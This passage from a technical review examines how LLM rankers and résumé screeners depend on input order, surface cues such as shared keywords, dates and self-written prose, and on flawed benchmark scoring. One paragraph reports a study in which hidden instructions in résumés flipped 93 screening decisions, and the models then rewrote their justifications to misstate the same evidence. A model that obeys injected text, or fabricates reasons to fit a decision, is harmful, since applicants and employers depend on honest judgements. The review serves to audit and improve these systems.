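STELLA had the best hit rate but by far the least consistent rankings. With plain prompting, two runs on the same films disagreed on the order of 18% of the 300 pairs. With STELLA they disagreed on 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same pattern appeared for all three models on both datasets. In the setting where Bito and colleagues plotted exposure, plain prompting gave early positions less exposure than later ones, and STELLA made exposure more even.

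STELLA's procedure explains part of this. In the calibration stage, it places a known relevant item at every input position and records in a table the position of the model's first choice. To rank a new list, it queries the model up to ten times on shuffled orders and keeps only the first choice from each. It uses these choices and the table to update a probability for each candidate, then sorts the candidates by probability. Ten queries yield at most ten first choices, so most of the 25 candidates never come first, and their probabilities depend largely on their positions in the shuffles. New shuffles then produce a different order. Tau counts a swap between places 20 and 21 as much as one between places 1 and 2, so disorder among the candidates never chosen first lowers it a lot.

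The top of the list must be changing as well as the lower places. If the top five stayed the same and the other 20 came in random order, tau would still average 0.37, three times the measured value. In their other paper, Bito and colleagues report top-five agreement of 0.22 for STELLA and 0.67 for plain prompting on similar lists of films. If agreement means the share of films in common, two random shortlists would score 0.20.

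This raises the possibility that STELLA's shortlists were close to random draws and that random draws do well on these lists. Neither paper tests this, and the results include no score for a random order. If four of the 25 films were relevant, five films picked at random would include at least one relevant film 62% of the time. On Amazon Books, every list contained at least one relevant item, so a random order would score 0.20 or more. The hit rates of all the methods and models there were between 0.21 and 0.26. STELLA's lead also mostly disappears under nDCG, where it came first in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

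The study shows that a better hit rate and flatter exposure can occur alongside less stable rankings. It is poor evidence that accurate rankers tend to be unstable, because none of these rankers may have been very accurate. Llama with plain prompting on Amazon Books had the opposite problem. Its rankings were fairly stable, with a tau of 0.70, but its hit rate was 0.21, so they had little to do with what the users went on to choose.

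### Résumés in every order

Larger and newer models also show order effects, even with very short lists. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from software to medicine. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Seven weaker versions lacked one to three of these, and seven stronger versions added up to three preferred qualifications. This gave 210 résumés with a known intended order within each job. Fifteen experts agreed with that order in about 80% of their 186 judgements, so it is reasonable but open to dispute.

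The construction follows Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, who presented each pair of résumés in random order. Randomising keeps the order from helping the better résumé on average, but it doesn't reveal how many of a model's errors the order caused. Roy and colleagues ran every order and compared them. They also tried six ways of asking for a judgement:

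| Interface | The model returns | Result across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | shortlist or reject | removing three required qualifications lowered the shortlisting rate in 14% to 86% of jobs |
| Ordinal | a grade from 1 to 5 | the same removals lowered the grade in 71% to 100% of jobs |
| Scalar | a score from 0 to 100 | the same removals lowered the score in 93% to 100% of jobs |
| Rubric | present, absent or unclear for each qualification | the models detected 26% to 87% of removals |
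| Pairwise | the stronger of two, or a tie | all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second |
| Listwise | a ranking of four | the strongest résumé did best in last place |

In the pairwise test, Nemotron chose the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, both models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the interface also allowed ties, which could account for some of the shortfall. Qin and colleagues' pairwise method tries both orders, so it would detect when a model's choice changes with the order, but it would score those cases as ties and couldn't tell which résumé is better.

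The listwise test used all 24 possible orders of four résumés. Each résumé appeared in each position six times, so the results don't depend on a chance selection of orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall, but its chance was highest when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the top. Four résumés fit easily into any current model's prompt, so the order effect doesn't require a long or crowded one.

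Scoring each résumé alone avoids the order problem but has other problems. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. Models also used the scoring scale differently. The cutoff that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

On average, names mattered much less than order. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall association between caste-associated surnames and scores. A parallel test with names associated with American racial and ethnic groups found significant differences for Nemotron but not for the other three models. Individual scores still sometimes differed widely between names. For example, GPT-OSS gave a software résumé that lacked two required qualifications 55 under one name and 78 under another.

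The audit also checked whether the models' stated reasons stayed consistent with their decisions. This part tested attacks rather than reordering. Either someone without the authority to do so asked the model to change its decision, or the résumé contained hidden instructions. In 2,191 comparisons, the model's ordinary decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of those decisions, and all 93 justifications acquired a new problem, compared with eight of the 2,098 justifications for decisions that didn't change. In one reversal, the model switched from rejecting an applicant to shortlisting them and changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met", although the résumé's evidence was the same.

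The 93 out of 93 result is less striking than it looks because the résumé's evidence stayed the same. If the first decision was sound, any argument for the opposite one had to misstate the evidence or contradict the verdict. Still, the example shows that a model can revise its account of a résumé to suit a decision that came from elsewhere. The same could happen when the order of the files changes the decision, though Roy and colleagues didn't test this. The employer would then read a plausible reason for a choice that depended on file order.

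### Moving the right candidate through the list

If the tester knows which candidate should win, a position sweep gives a more direct measurement. The tester puts the right candidate in each input position in turn, keeps the others in the same relative order, and records where the ranker places the right candidate.

Du and Liu tested the effect of input order using real job postings from a recruitment platform. Each list held one résumé that the recruiters had approved for the job and 14 random others. They tested ChatGLM3-6B with and without fine-tuning on the task, and GLM-4, a commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters. The position of the matching résumé affected all three models, and fine-tuning raised the scores without removing the effect. These models are fairly old. The random résumés were also easy to rule out, since many probably came from other occupations, and order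 may well matter more when applicants are closely matched.

If the first résumé is always labelled A and the second B, a simple sweep through the positions cannot distinguish a ranker's preference for the letter B from a preference for second place. To measure the preference for a label, Du and Liu attach that label to the matching résumé and move the two together through all 15 positions, while the other résumés carry a fixed set of different labels. To measure the preference for a position, they assign the labels at random for each job, so that no letter is tied to one position.

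Qiao and colleagues moved a relevant passage through positions 1 to 20 of the input list. Three existing rerankers did best when the passage was near the front and got worse as it moved back. DebiasFirst, the ranker they trained to counteract this bias, performed almost equally well at every position. It did worse than one of the existing rerankers when the passage was in the first three positions, and worse than the other two when it was in the first four. Some of those rerankers' quality at the front of the list evidently came from the position itself.

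### Averaging, repeated selection and separate encoding

The simplest remedy is to rank several shuffles and combine the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, choose the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all the runs. With 20 passages in one prompt and a strong first-stage retriever, combining 20 shuffles raised GPT-4's nDCG from 73.2 to 76.9 on one test set and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. Across all their tests, five shuffles gave about 67% of the improvement that twenty gave. For the employer, ranking 200 résumés with sliding windows takes 19 calls, so five shuffles take 95, fewer than the 200 needed to score each résumé alone.

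Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, provided that each run orders some candidates correctly and places the rest at random. The proof doesn't cover errors that recur in every run. If the model always overrates a certain kind of résumé, the combined ranking will overrate it too. If the model only copies its input, combining many shuffles produces an arbitrary order that doesn't depend on the original one and reflects no judgement of the candidates.

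Repeated selection, or SGS, gave the most consistent rankings in the study by Bito and colleagues. It resembles the whole-pool selection of Li and colleagues, with a new shuffle before every choice. A full ranking of 25 candidates takes 25 consecutive calls, but an employer who wants only five names could stop after five. The method had little effect on quality. Llama's hit rate rose from 0.556 to 0.563 on films and fell from 0.215 to 0.212 on books.

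InvariRank, the ranker that Bito and colleagues present in *One Pass, Any Order*, changes the model itself so that order can't enter the score. It needs only one call. The program blocks the model from looking at other candidates while it processes one, and numbers the words of every candidate as if that candidate came directly after the shared context. The score is then

sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ),

without the two terms that carried the order. On lists of 25 films, a fine-tuned Llama model reached a tau of 0.988, against 0.886 for the same training without these changes. By the formula tau should be exactly 1, and the remaining gap may come from rounding in the model's arithmetic. Blocking the view of other candidates did most of the work, with a tau of 0.919 on its own. Renumbering the words without it gave only 0.539.

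This stability came with some loss of accuracy. The hit rate at 5 was 0.970 instead of 0.988, and for Mistral on Amazon Books it was 0.522 instead of 0.563. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model loses useful comparisons when it can't see the other candidates. In effect, InvariRank does pointwise ranking in a single call. Anyone using a commercial model, whose internals are closed, can get the same protection by sending each candidate separately, which takes N calls for N candidates.

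Some designs keep part of the comparison between candidates. Du and Liu let the first ten tokens of each résumé attend to the whole prompt and the remaining tokens attend only to their own résumé, so the model compares applicants through those ten tokens. In *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a model to score each passage twice, once with the others in view and once without them, and use the second score to correct the first.

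Those who can retrain the model can also balance its training data. Qiao and colleagues compared a single run of DebiasFirst with a reranker trained without their corrections, whose results were averaged over shuffled inputs. The single run was better in all 20 comparisons on one test set and in 17 of 20 on another. Averaging DebiasFirst's results over shuffled inputs improved them a little further.

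An employer who can't do any of this should at least shuffle the files before each search. This prevents alphabetical order from disadvantaging the same applicants for every job, though a single shuffle doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

### What the test can't settle

A ranking that changes with the input order doesn't prove that the model skipped any candidate. The model may have processed every résumé, scored several about equally, and used position to break the tie. Swapping two applicants doesn't hurt the employer if it would be equally happy with either. Replacing a clearly better applicant with a worse one is more serious, but tau gives both changes the same weight.

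A permutation test shuffles the candidates, which removes information that a ranker might use in practice. A ranker that relies on an informative first-stage order fails the test, even though relying on that order may improve its results. The loss of quality on shuffled lists can therefore overstate how much this reliance hurts results in ordinary use.

Passing the test proves even less. A program that counts how often each résumé contains the word "warehouse" gives the same ranking for every input order, as long as it doesn't break ties by input position. Its PPI and GPI are 0, its tau is 1 and its exposure is k/K at every position. A program that sorts the applicants by file name gets the same scores without opening any of the files.

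## Surface cues as a substitute for the stated criterion

A program that ranks applicants by how often the word "warehouse" appears in their résumés reads every résumé, but it doesn't judge whether anyone can run a warehouse. A language model can end up ranking candidates in a similar way if a simple feature predicted most of the labels in its training data.

Suppose a model learns from pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant passage, and the query's rarest word appears in 90% of the relevant passages and 20% of the irrelevant ones. A ranker that only checks for that word gets a pair right when just the relevant passage contains it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs. In another 26%, both passages or neither contain the word, so the ranker guesses and is right half the time. In the remaining 2%, just the irrelevant passage contains the word, and the ranker is wrong. Its total accuracy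 is 72% + 13% = 85%. Training rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so understanding the passages can add at most 15 points to the accuracy it gets from checking for the word.

The rare word is a surface cue, a feature that often accompanies quality but is not the criterion. A recent date, polished prose or a promising first paragraph can also be a surface cue.

### Two tests for a surface cue

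A partial-input baseline hides part of the input and measures how much of the score survives. The tester can hide the query, so that the ranker has to pick the best résumés without the advertisement, or hide all but the first few hundred words of each candidate. Even a poor ranking scores above zero, so the tester should subtract a floor, such as the score of a random order or of the first-stage order:

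share surviving = (S_partial − S_floor) / (S_full − S_floor).

If a ranker keeps most of its score when part of the input is hidden, the test set can be passed without that part. This doesn't prove that a ranker given the full input ignored it, since the ranker may have used it to reach the same score. To find out whether a particular ranker uses the hidden text, the tester has to compare its output with and without that text. The employer can run a similar test without any labels by submitting the 200 résumés with an advertisement for an accountant in place of the original. If the same five names come back, the original advertisement had little influence on the shortlist.

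A minimal edit changes only one thing about a candidate. A tester might change only the surface cue by adding the word "warehouse" to an applicant's hobbies, or change only how well the applicant meets the criterion by reducing six years of running a distribution centre to six months.

| | Place moves when only the criterion changes | Place stays when only the criterion changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Place stays when only the cue changes** | consistent with judging by the criterion | the ranker responds to neither |
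| **Place moves when only the cue changes** | the ranker uses both | the cue has replaced the criterion |

Roy and colleagues edited only the résumé text relevant to the criterion, by removing required qualifications. Any edit can change a close ranking, so this kind of test also needs a neutral edit for comparison, such as a reworded sentence, and a fixed input order.

### Shared words

Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms to move up in the results. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar tactic on nine language models. The researchers made 100-word passages out of random words, with and without the query inserted at a random point, and asked the models to grade their relevance from 0 to 3. GPT-4 gave every passage without the query a 0, but with the shortest of three prompts, it graded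 about 26% of the passages containing the query as perfectly relevant.

The nonsense did not mislead GPT-4o at all. Its grades for real but irrelevant passages with the query inserted were too high by 0.16 on average, compared with 1.39 for Cohere's Command-R. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as humans agreed with each other, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the problem. All nine models are now old, and the test measured grades, not rankings. But a pointwise ranker sorts by such grades, so the same errors would carry over to its rankings.

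Ordinary training can make a model depend on words that a passage shares with the query. In *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to pick the more relevant of two passages, using a million English examples from MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries and passages. On English test queries, the model's mean reciprocal rank, out of 100, rose from 51.1 to 72.4. They also had GPT-5 write 200 test items in which only the irrelevant passage shared keywords with the query. The fine-tuned model got 62 of these wrong, while the original model made no errors. After GPT-5 rewrote the irrelevant passages to remove the shared words, the fine-tuned model got half of the 62 right.

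The shared words therefore seem to have caused about 31 of the errors, but not the rest. The number could be lower, because a rewrite can change more than the keywords and the study had no neutral rewrite for comparison. In the reverse test, only the relevant passage shared words with the query. The fine-tuned model chose that passage in all 204 items, and in 97.6% of them after the shared words were removed. It could evidently recognise relevance without shared words, and made errors mostly when the irrelevant passage shared words with the query.

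Ranking across languages removes most of this cue, since a German question and an Italian passage share few words except names. Relevant passages shared 0.90 more words with the query than irrelevant ones did within a language, and 0.20 more across languages. The fine-tuned model's reciprocal rank averaged 62.7 within a language and 52.7 across languages, though some of that gap may arise because ranking across languages is harder. Training on queries that mix languages reduced the 62 errors to 20, and mixing languages in the passages too reduced them to 11. Neither version improved cross-lingual ranking much, and the better one averaged 53.4. The correlation between word overlap and ranking quality was weak, at 0.28 within a language and 0.18 across languages. Mao and colleagues ran the error test only within one language, so it can't show that shared words cause mistakes between languages.

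If language models mainly matched keywords, their rankings would look like BM25's. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) checked this with 345 pools of eight news articles. Professional editors had grouped the articles by topic, and the first sentence of the editor's summary was the query. In each pool, every ranker received the same eight articles, each cut to 600 characters, so differences between the rankings could not come from the search stage.

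| Model | Kendall's tau with BM25 | Pairs ordered as BM25 orders them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 71% |

Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs. The models' top three articles also covered 5 to 9 percentage points fewer of the query's words than BM25's top three. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply matching keywords, but it doesn't show what they used instead. The articles in a pool are all on one topic and many may be equally good, so some of the disagreement with BM25 may be arbitrary. GPT-5-mini, presumably the most capable of the three, agreed with BM25 the most, which would make sense if shared words are some evidence that an article is good.

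In a second experiment, on 123 web queries with 100 labelled passages each, Arat and Sefer compared GPT-5.4-mini with a small cross-encoder. On average, 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's top three passages were relevant, compared with 69% of the cross-encoder's, but the two lists shared only about one passage. Every query had at least five highly relevant passages, so two good lists could differ. Still, two rankers with similar scores can evidently choose by quite different criteria.

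### The first 512 tokens

The start of a document is often a fair guide to the rest. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models with baselines that ran the same model on only the first 512 tokens of each document. On the standard collections, no long-document model beat its baseline by more than 5% on average. In the paper's earlier version, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), the model with the largest gain took 2.5 times as long to run as the same model on truncated documents.

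This may be due to the test collections rather than to the models ignoring everything after the first page or so. In MS MARCO, about 86% of relevant passages start within the first 477 tokens of the document and 71% also end there, so the truncated model usually receives the entire passage that makes a document relevant. In Robust04, a collection of news articles and government documents, the average document has only about 600 tokens, so truncation removes little.

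To separate the two explanations, Boytsov and colleagues built new documents from MS MARCO passages, each with one relevant passage that starts at token 512 or later. The truncated models could not see that passage and fell to chance level. Many models with access to the full text also fell to chance, including RankGPT running on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A simple design called MaxP, which scores each chunk of a document separately and keeps the highest score, did well without further training. After fine-tuning on the new documents, most of the models that had done poorly beat MaxP by 13% to 28%.

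Those models were able to use later text, but their original training data rarely required it because the answers came early there too. A weakness in a test collection can therefore become a weakness in rankers trained on similar data. This explanation is harder to check for the commercial models, whose training data isn't public. A patchwork document with one relevant passage is also unusual, and a model that judges a page by its main topic could reasonably pass over it.

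In hiring, a ranker that used only the first 512 tokens would leave out 58% of an average-length résumé in Du and Liu's data, perhaps including a qualification listed at the end, such as a forklift licence.

### Publication dates

Researchers can change a passage's date without changing anything else in it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, rerank BM25's top 100 passages for 129 queries. They then added a false publication date to every passage, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last, and had the model rank the list again. The mean year of the top ten rose for every model, by between 0.82 years (Qwen2.5-72B on one query set) and 4.78 years (Llama 3 8B on the other). One passage moved 95 places.

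Because the dates span a century, a single passage rising from 58th place to 10th would be enough to produce the shift of 4.78 years.

The bigger problem is that the top ten started with the ten oldest dates. Any change in its membership makes it newer, even if the dates have no effect on the model. The second ranking also began from a different input order, which can change the result by itself. Fang and colleagues point out that the upper places became newer and the lower ones older, but random reshuffling would do that too. Their design lacks a second ranking without dates as a control. Another useful control would put the newest dates at the top. If the dates had no influence, the top ten would then become older by the same amount.

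The paper's pairwise test is more convincing. Four open-weight models chose between two passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. The average rate of switching to the passage dated 2025 ranged from 8% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B to 25% for Llama 3 8B.

Equally graded passages are hard to separate, though, so almost any added text might change a model's choice in some pairs. Repeating the test with the dates swapped would show how often this happens. If Llama 3 70B switched in 25% of pairs when the other passage looked newer and in 10% when it looked older, recency would account for about 15 percentage points. Neither choice is wrong by the assessors' grades, so preferring the newer passage could be a reasonable way to break ties between relevant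 passages, and all four models did switch more often between two relevant passages than between two irrelevant ones (30% versus 11% for Llama 3 70B).

### Résumés written by the judging model

When an applicant writes a résumé with a language model and the employer ranks it with one, style can become a cue. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had several models write a new one from the rest. Each model then compared its own summary of an applicant with the human-written one, shown in random order, and chose the stronger.

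A model might choose its own summary because it is better written. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the advantage β that remains after a regression accounts for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They convert it into a difference between two probabilities:

bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β).

The bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other. It ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models, so they picked their own summary in roughly 84% to 91% of otherwise comparable pairs. As a second check on quality, 18 human raters each compared 30 pairs. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

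GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently prefer their own summaries to those of other models. They may favour machine-written prose in general, in which case "self-preference" may be the wrong name for their behaviour. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own summaries, by 69 points over Llama's and 28 over GPT-4o's.

The judging models saw only the two summaries, without a job advertisement or the rest of the résumé, and the prompt asked which summary presented skills and experience better. The study therefore can't show how much style would matter if the models also had a full work history and a stated requirement. The summaries may also have differed in substance. A model that wrote from the whole résumé could mention a qualification missing from the applicant's own summary, and some of the human summaries were only a few words long. The regression corrects for these differences only as far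 as its measures of length and similarity capture them.

Telling the judging model to ignore who wrote the text, or letting smaller models outvote it, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The applicants' qualifications stayed the same, so at least that part of the preference did not depend on qualifications.

### Conditions that barely move the ranking

The query can be edited in the same way. The 2025 benchmark InfoSearch has three versions of each query: a plain one, one with a condition such as "written for non-experts", and one with the opposite condition. Its WISE score is positive if documents that meet the condition rise in the ranking when the condition is added and fall when it is reversed. A ranker that ignores the condition scores about zero, and one that moves those documents the wrong way scores below zero.

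*Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) compares the published scores with those of its own system, DMReranker. RankZephyr had the best average among the open models.

| Condition | RankZephyr | GPT-4o | DMReranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 7.4 | 7.4 | 52.1 |
| Length | 7.8 | 10.2 | 37.9 |
| Format | 7.8 | 21.9 | 45.3 |
| Source | −0.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 |
| Language | 10.6 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
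| Keyword | 53.9 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Average | 14.5 | 33.5 | 50.9 |

GPT-4o and RankZephyr both did best on the keyword condition, which a ranker can check by looking for a word. They barely responded to the intended audience. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq took these scores from the original InfoSearch paper without rerunning the models, so the scores are not evidence about the models of 2026.

DMReranker splits the request into a topic and a list of conditions. A 9-billion-parameter model answers a separate question about each, and the program multiplies the resulting probabilities. In an example with made-up numbers, an expert forum post has a 0.9 probability of being useful but a 0.1 probability of suiting a general reader, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A plainer manual with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.63 and ranks above it.

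On 300 of the queries, the same small model also answered a single combined question, whether the document was useful given the whole request. Its average WISE was 32.9 with the combined question and 47.6 with separate questions, which raised the score on audience by 46.9 points. So the model could tell who a document was written for, but this had much less effect on its answer to the combined question. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model can judge a criterion and still not use it.

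Dropping the condition questions gives a partial-input baseline that ranks by topic alone. On queries with a condition its nDCG was 64.8, against 78.3 for the full system, so 83% of the score seems to survive. But the search system that supplied the candidates already scored 64.3. With that as the floor, the share surviving is

(64.8 − 64.3) / (78.3 − 64.3) = 4%.

For the reversed conditions the same calculation gives 64%, so a ranker could do fairly well on those while ignoring them.

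DMReranker's lead may overstate its advantage, because Ahmed and Al Musaddiq wrote its list of document attributes with the six InfoSearch conditions in mind and tried out the system on 120 of the test queries. On a stricter measure, which also requires the matching document's own score to rise, GPT-4o scored 32.1 and DMReranker 19.2. This measure puts DMReranker at a disadvantage, because DMReranker multiplies a document's score by another probability, which can never raise it. When the measure is calculated from ranks, DMReranker scores 67.0.

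### Telling a shortcut from a sound heuristic

A ranker that responds to a surface cue isn't necessarily making a mistake. BM25 works as a first stage because relevant documents tend to share words with the query. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that word matching sways human assessors too.

Whether a cue deserves weight depends on what it adds to the rest of the text. Write C for the cue and X for everything else in the candidate. If

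P(good | X, C) = P(good | X),

the cue adds nothing once the ranker has taken in the rest, and a ranker that has read X should give C no weight. For a query about who won a football final in 1966, the publication date hardly matters if both passages give the answer. If two passages state different fees for the same visa, the date may be the best evidence of which fee is current. A sound heuristic would use the date for the visa and disregard it for the football. A tester can check this by adding the same dates to both kinds of query and comparing the effects. Fang and colleagues pooled all their queries, so their results can't settle it.

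The second check is how the ranker behaves when the cue and the criterion conflict. Mao and colleagues' fine-tuned model chose wrongly in 31% of such cases. If conflicts made up 2% of pairs, as in the invented training set, these errors would affect only about 0.6% of all decisions, and an employer might accept that for a cheaper ranker. But the errors aren't spread evenly. An applicant who "ran a distribution centre" is a conflict case for every warehouse job, and is at a disadvantage each time.

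A cue can also stop being informative once most applicants use it. An applicant can easily add a recent date or a few query words, or run a résumé through the employer's own model. A ranker that learned the cue from older data will keep rewarding it, which puts applicants who didn't know about it at a disadvantage.

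## Benchmarks that reward a ranker for judging nothing

Some evaluation code gives high scores to a ranker that ignores the candidates' content, such as one that assigns all 200 résumés the same score. The clearest case comes from research on knowledge graphs, where this fault inflated several results published in 2018 and 2019.

### A perfect score for a constant

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). Many true facts are missing, so researchers train models to predict them. Given "Warsaw, capital of", a model scores every entity in the graph as a possible tail, and the evaluation records where the right one ranks. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank. FB15k-237, a standard test set, has 14,541 entities.

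*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) reports that some new neural networks did very well on the FB15k-237 test set but not on a second one. CapsE beat an older model, ConvE, by 61% on FB15k-237 but trailed it by 3% on the other. ConvKB beat ConvE by 22% on the first and trailed it by 42% on the second. Sun and colleagues found ties in the raw scores. For one fact, ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong entities exactly the same score as the right one.

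The ties came from the networks' design. These models pass their neurons' values through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the correct facts in the test set, 87% of ConvKB's neurons and 92% of CapsE's were zero, compared with 41% of ConvE's. If nearly all the numbers describing an entity are zero, the final step gives it the same score as many others. On average, ConvKB tied 125 wrong entities with the right one and CapsE tied 197, while ConvE had almost no ties.

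The evaluation code then had to decide where the right entity belonged among its ties. The code for ConvKB and CapsE put the right entity at the start of the list before sorting. A stable sort leaves equal items in the order it found them, so the right entity came out ahead of every wrong one with the same score. Sun and colleagues compared this rule with two others. If a entities score higher than the right one and t others tie with it, its rank is:

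| Rule | Right entity's place before sorting | Rank after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top | first | a + 1 |
| Random | anywhere | a + 1 + t/2 on average |
| Bottom | last | a + t + 1 |

If nothing scored higher than the right entity for the fact with 8,520 ties, that entity ranks 1st under the top rule, 8,521st under the bottom rule, and 4,261st on average under the random rule. Its reciprocal rank is 1 under the top rule and averages about 0.001 under the random rule. A model that gives every entity the same score would get a perfect benchmark result under the top rule, because the right entity would rank first for every fact.

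Sun and colleagues reran the published models under all three rules, with these mean reciprocal ranks:

| Model | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

CapsE fell from the best of the four to the worst. KBAT also fell far below its published score of 0.518, but that was because Sun and colleagues reran it after fixing a leak of test-set facts into the code that generates its wrong examples.

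CapsE was still judging something, since a constant output with ties broken at random would score about 0.0007 on this test set, far below CapsE's 0.150. The top rule had hidden how often CapsE gave the right entity the same score as many others. Its random score is close to its bottom score because reciprocal rank falls steeply after the first few places, and a right answer tied for first with 197 others earns only 0.03 on average. Later work adopted the random rule. In *MLMLM*, for example, Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues (2020) used it even though they found that their own model didn't have the problem.

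Language models that grade in whole numbers can produce ties too. Suppose a model grades 200 résumés from 1 to 5 and gives the right applicant and 30 others a 5. If the test file lists the right applicant first, a stable sort puts that applicant 1st, whereas breaking ties at random gives an average place of 16th. A tester can check whether ties affect the score by computing it twice, once with every tie broken in favour of the right candidate and once with every tie broken against, and seeing whether the results differ.

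### Default orders

Qin and colleagues' pairwise ranking method breaks ties by first-stage order. This gives the ranker credit for the search engine's work, though it doesn't leak the answer. A listwise model gets even more of this credit when its answer is incomplete.

RankGPT adds any candidates missing from the model's answer to the end in input order, so an empty answer returns the first-stage ranking unchanged. The developer toolkit LlamaIndex has a version of the same method, *rankgpt rerank*, which returns the input order if the model sends back no message. It also cuts each passage to its first 300 words, so the model would never see the last 600 words of a 900-word résumé.

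This code finds the candidate numbers in the model's answer by replacing every character that isn't a digit with a space. If the model replied "Sorry, I can only compare 4 résumés at a time", the code would output a complete, well-formed ranking with candidate 4 first and everyone else in input order.

With such a default, a model that returned nothing in Liu and colleagues' single-prompt test would have kept BM25's nDCG of 50.6 and beaten Mistral 7B.

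Occasional failures are harder to notice. Suppose a model scores 74.8 when it answers and returns nothing for a fifth of the queries. If those queries are typical, its average is

0.8 × 74.8 + 0.2 × 50.6 = 70.0.

If the program completes failed answers with the first-stage ranking, a ranker that fails every fifth time looks only slightly weaker. With a first stage that scores 70 alone, the average would be 73.8, and the failures would cost only one point. This default may be sensible for an employer, since a keyword ranking is more useful than an error message. But a benchmark score should come with the number of answers that the program had to complete.

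Some scoring programs leave missing answers out of the average. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to cases. One of these, ConditionalQA, averages only over the questions that have a prediction. A file with 284 right answers and one wrong one scores 284/285, and deleting the wrong answer raises the score to 1.

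They measured the effect on real responses to 285 questions. Some responses were missing because the model's output did not fit the required format.

| Model | Missing answers | Score as published code computes it | Score with missing answers counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.0 | 47.2 |

Gemma appears level with Haiku under the original code but is 11 points behind under the revised code. The original code rewarded a model for answering fewer questions. The corrected scores don't measure only skill either, because the missing answers partly reflect the output format that Xiao and Cai chose.

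### Ranking against a small random sample

Scoring a whole catalogue for every test query takes a lot of computation, so recommendation researchers have often ranked the right item against a small random sample, typically about 100 others. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle (2020) showed that this sampling can change which system looks best, even on average over many samples.

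If the right item truly ranks r-th among n items and the tester samples m of the others, its expected rank in the sample is

1 + m(r − 1)/(n − 1).

An item that ranks 500th in a catalogue of 10,000 has an expected rank of about 6 against a sample of 100. It makes the top ten of the sample about 97% of the time, although it is far outside the top ten of the catalogue.

A ranker can score well without judging much if the test ranks the right item against only a random sample of the others. For example, a catalogue might hold 10,000 films, with the one a user wants always among the 1,000 best known. A ranker that ignores the user's history and lists those 1,000 first, in random order, would place the right film in the top ten of the full catalogue for 1% of users. Against 100 random films, it would place the right film in the top ten for 88%. A second ranker might put the right film first for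 30% of users and somewhere in the middle of the catalogue for the rest, which would place it in the top ten for about 30% of users in both tests. The second ranker is much more useful, yet it scores far lower than the first on the sampled test.

Krichene and Rendle also showed that as the sample shrinks, measures meant to give more weight to the top of the list behave more and more like a plain count of correctly ordered pairs. They advise avoiding sampling where possible and offer corrections for when it is necessary.

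This matters less for most of the passage-ranking tests described so far, because a search engine chose the other candidates and many of them look relevant. It does apply to Du and Liu's lists, where the other 14 résumés were random.

### Judges that preferred a constant reply

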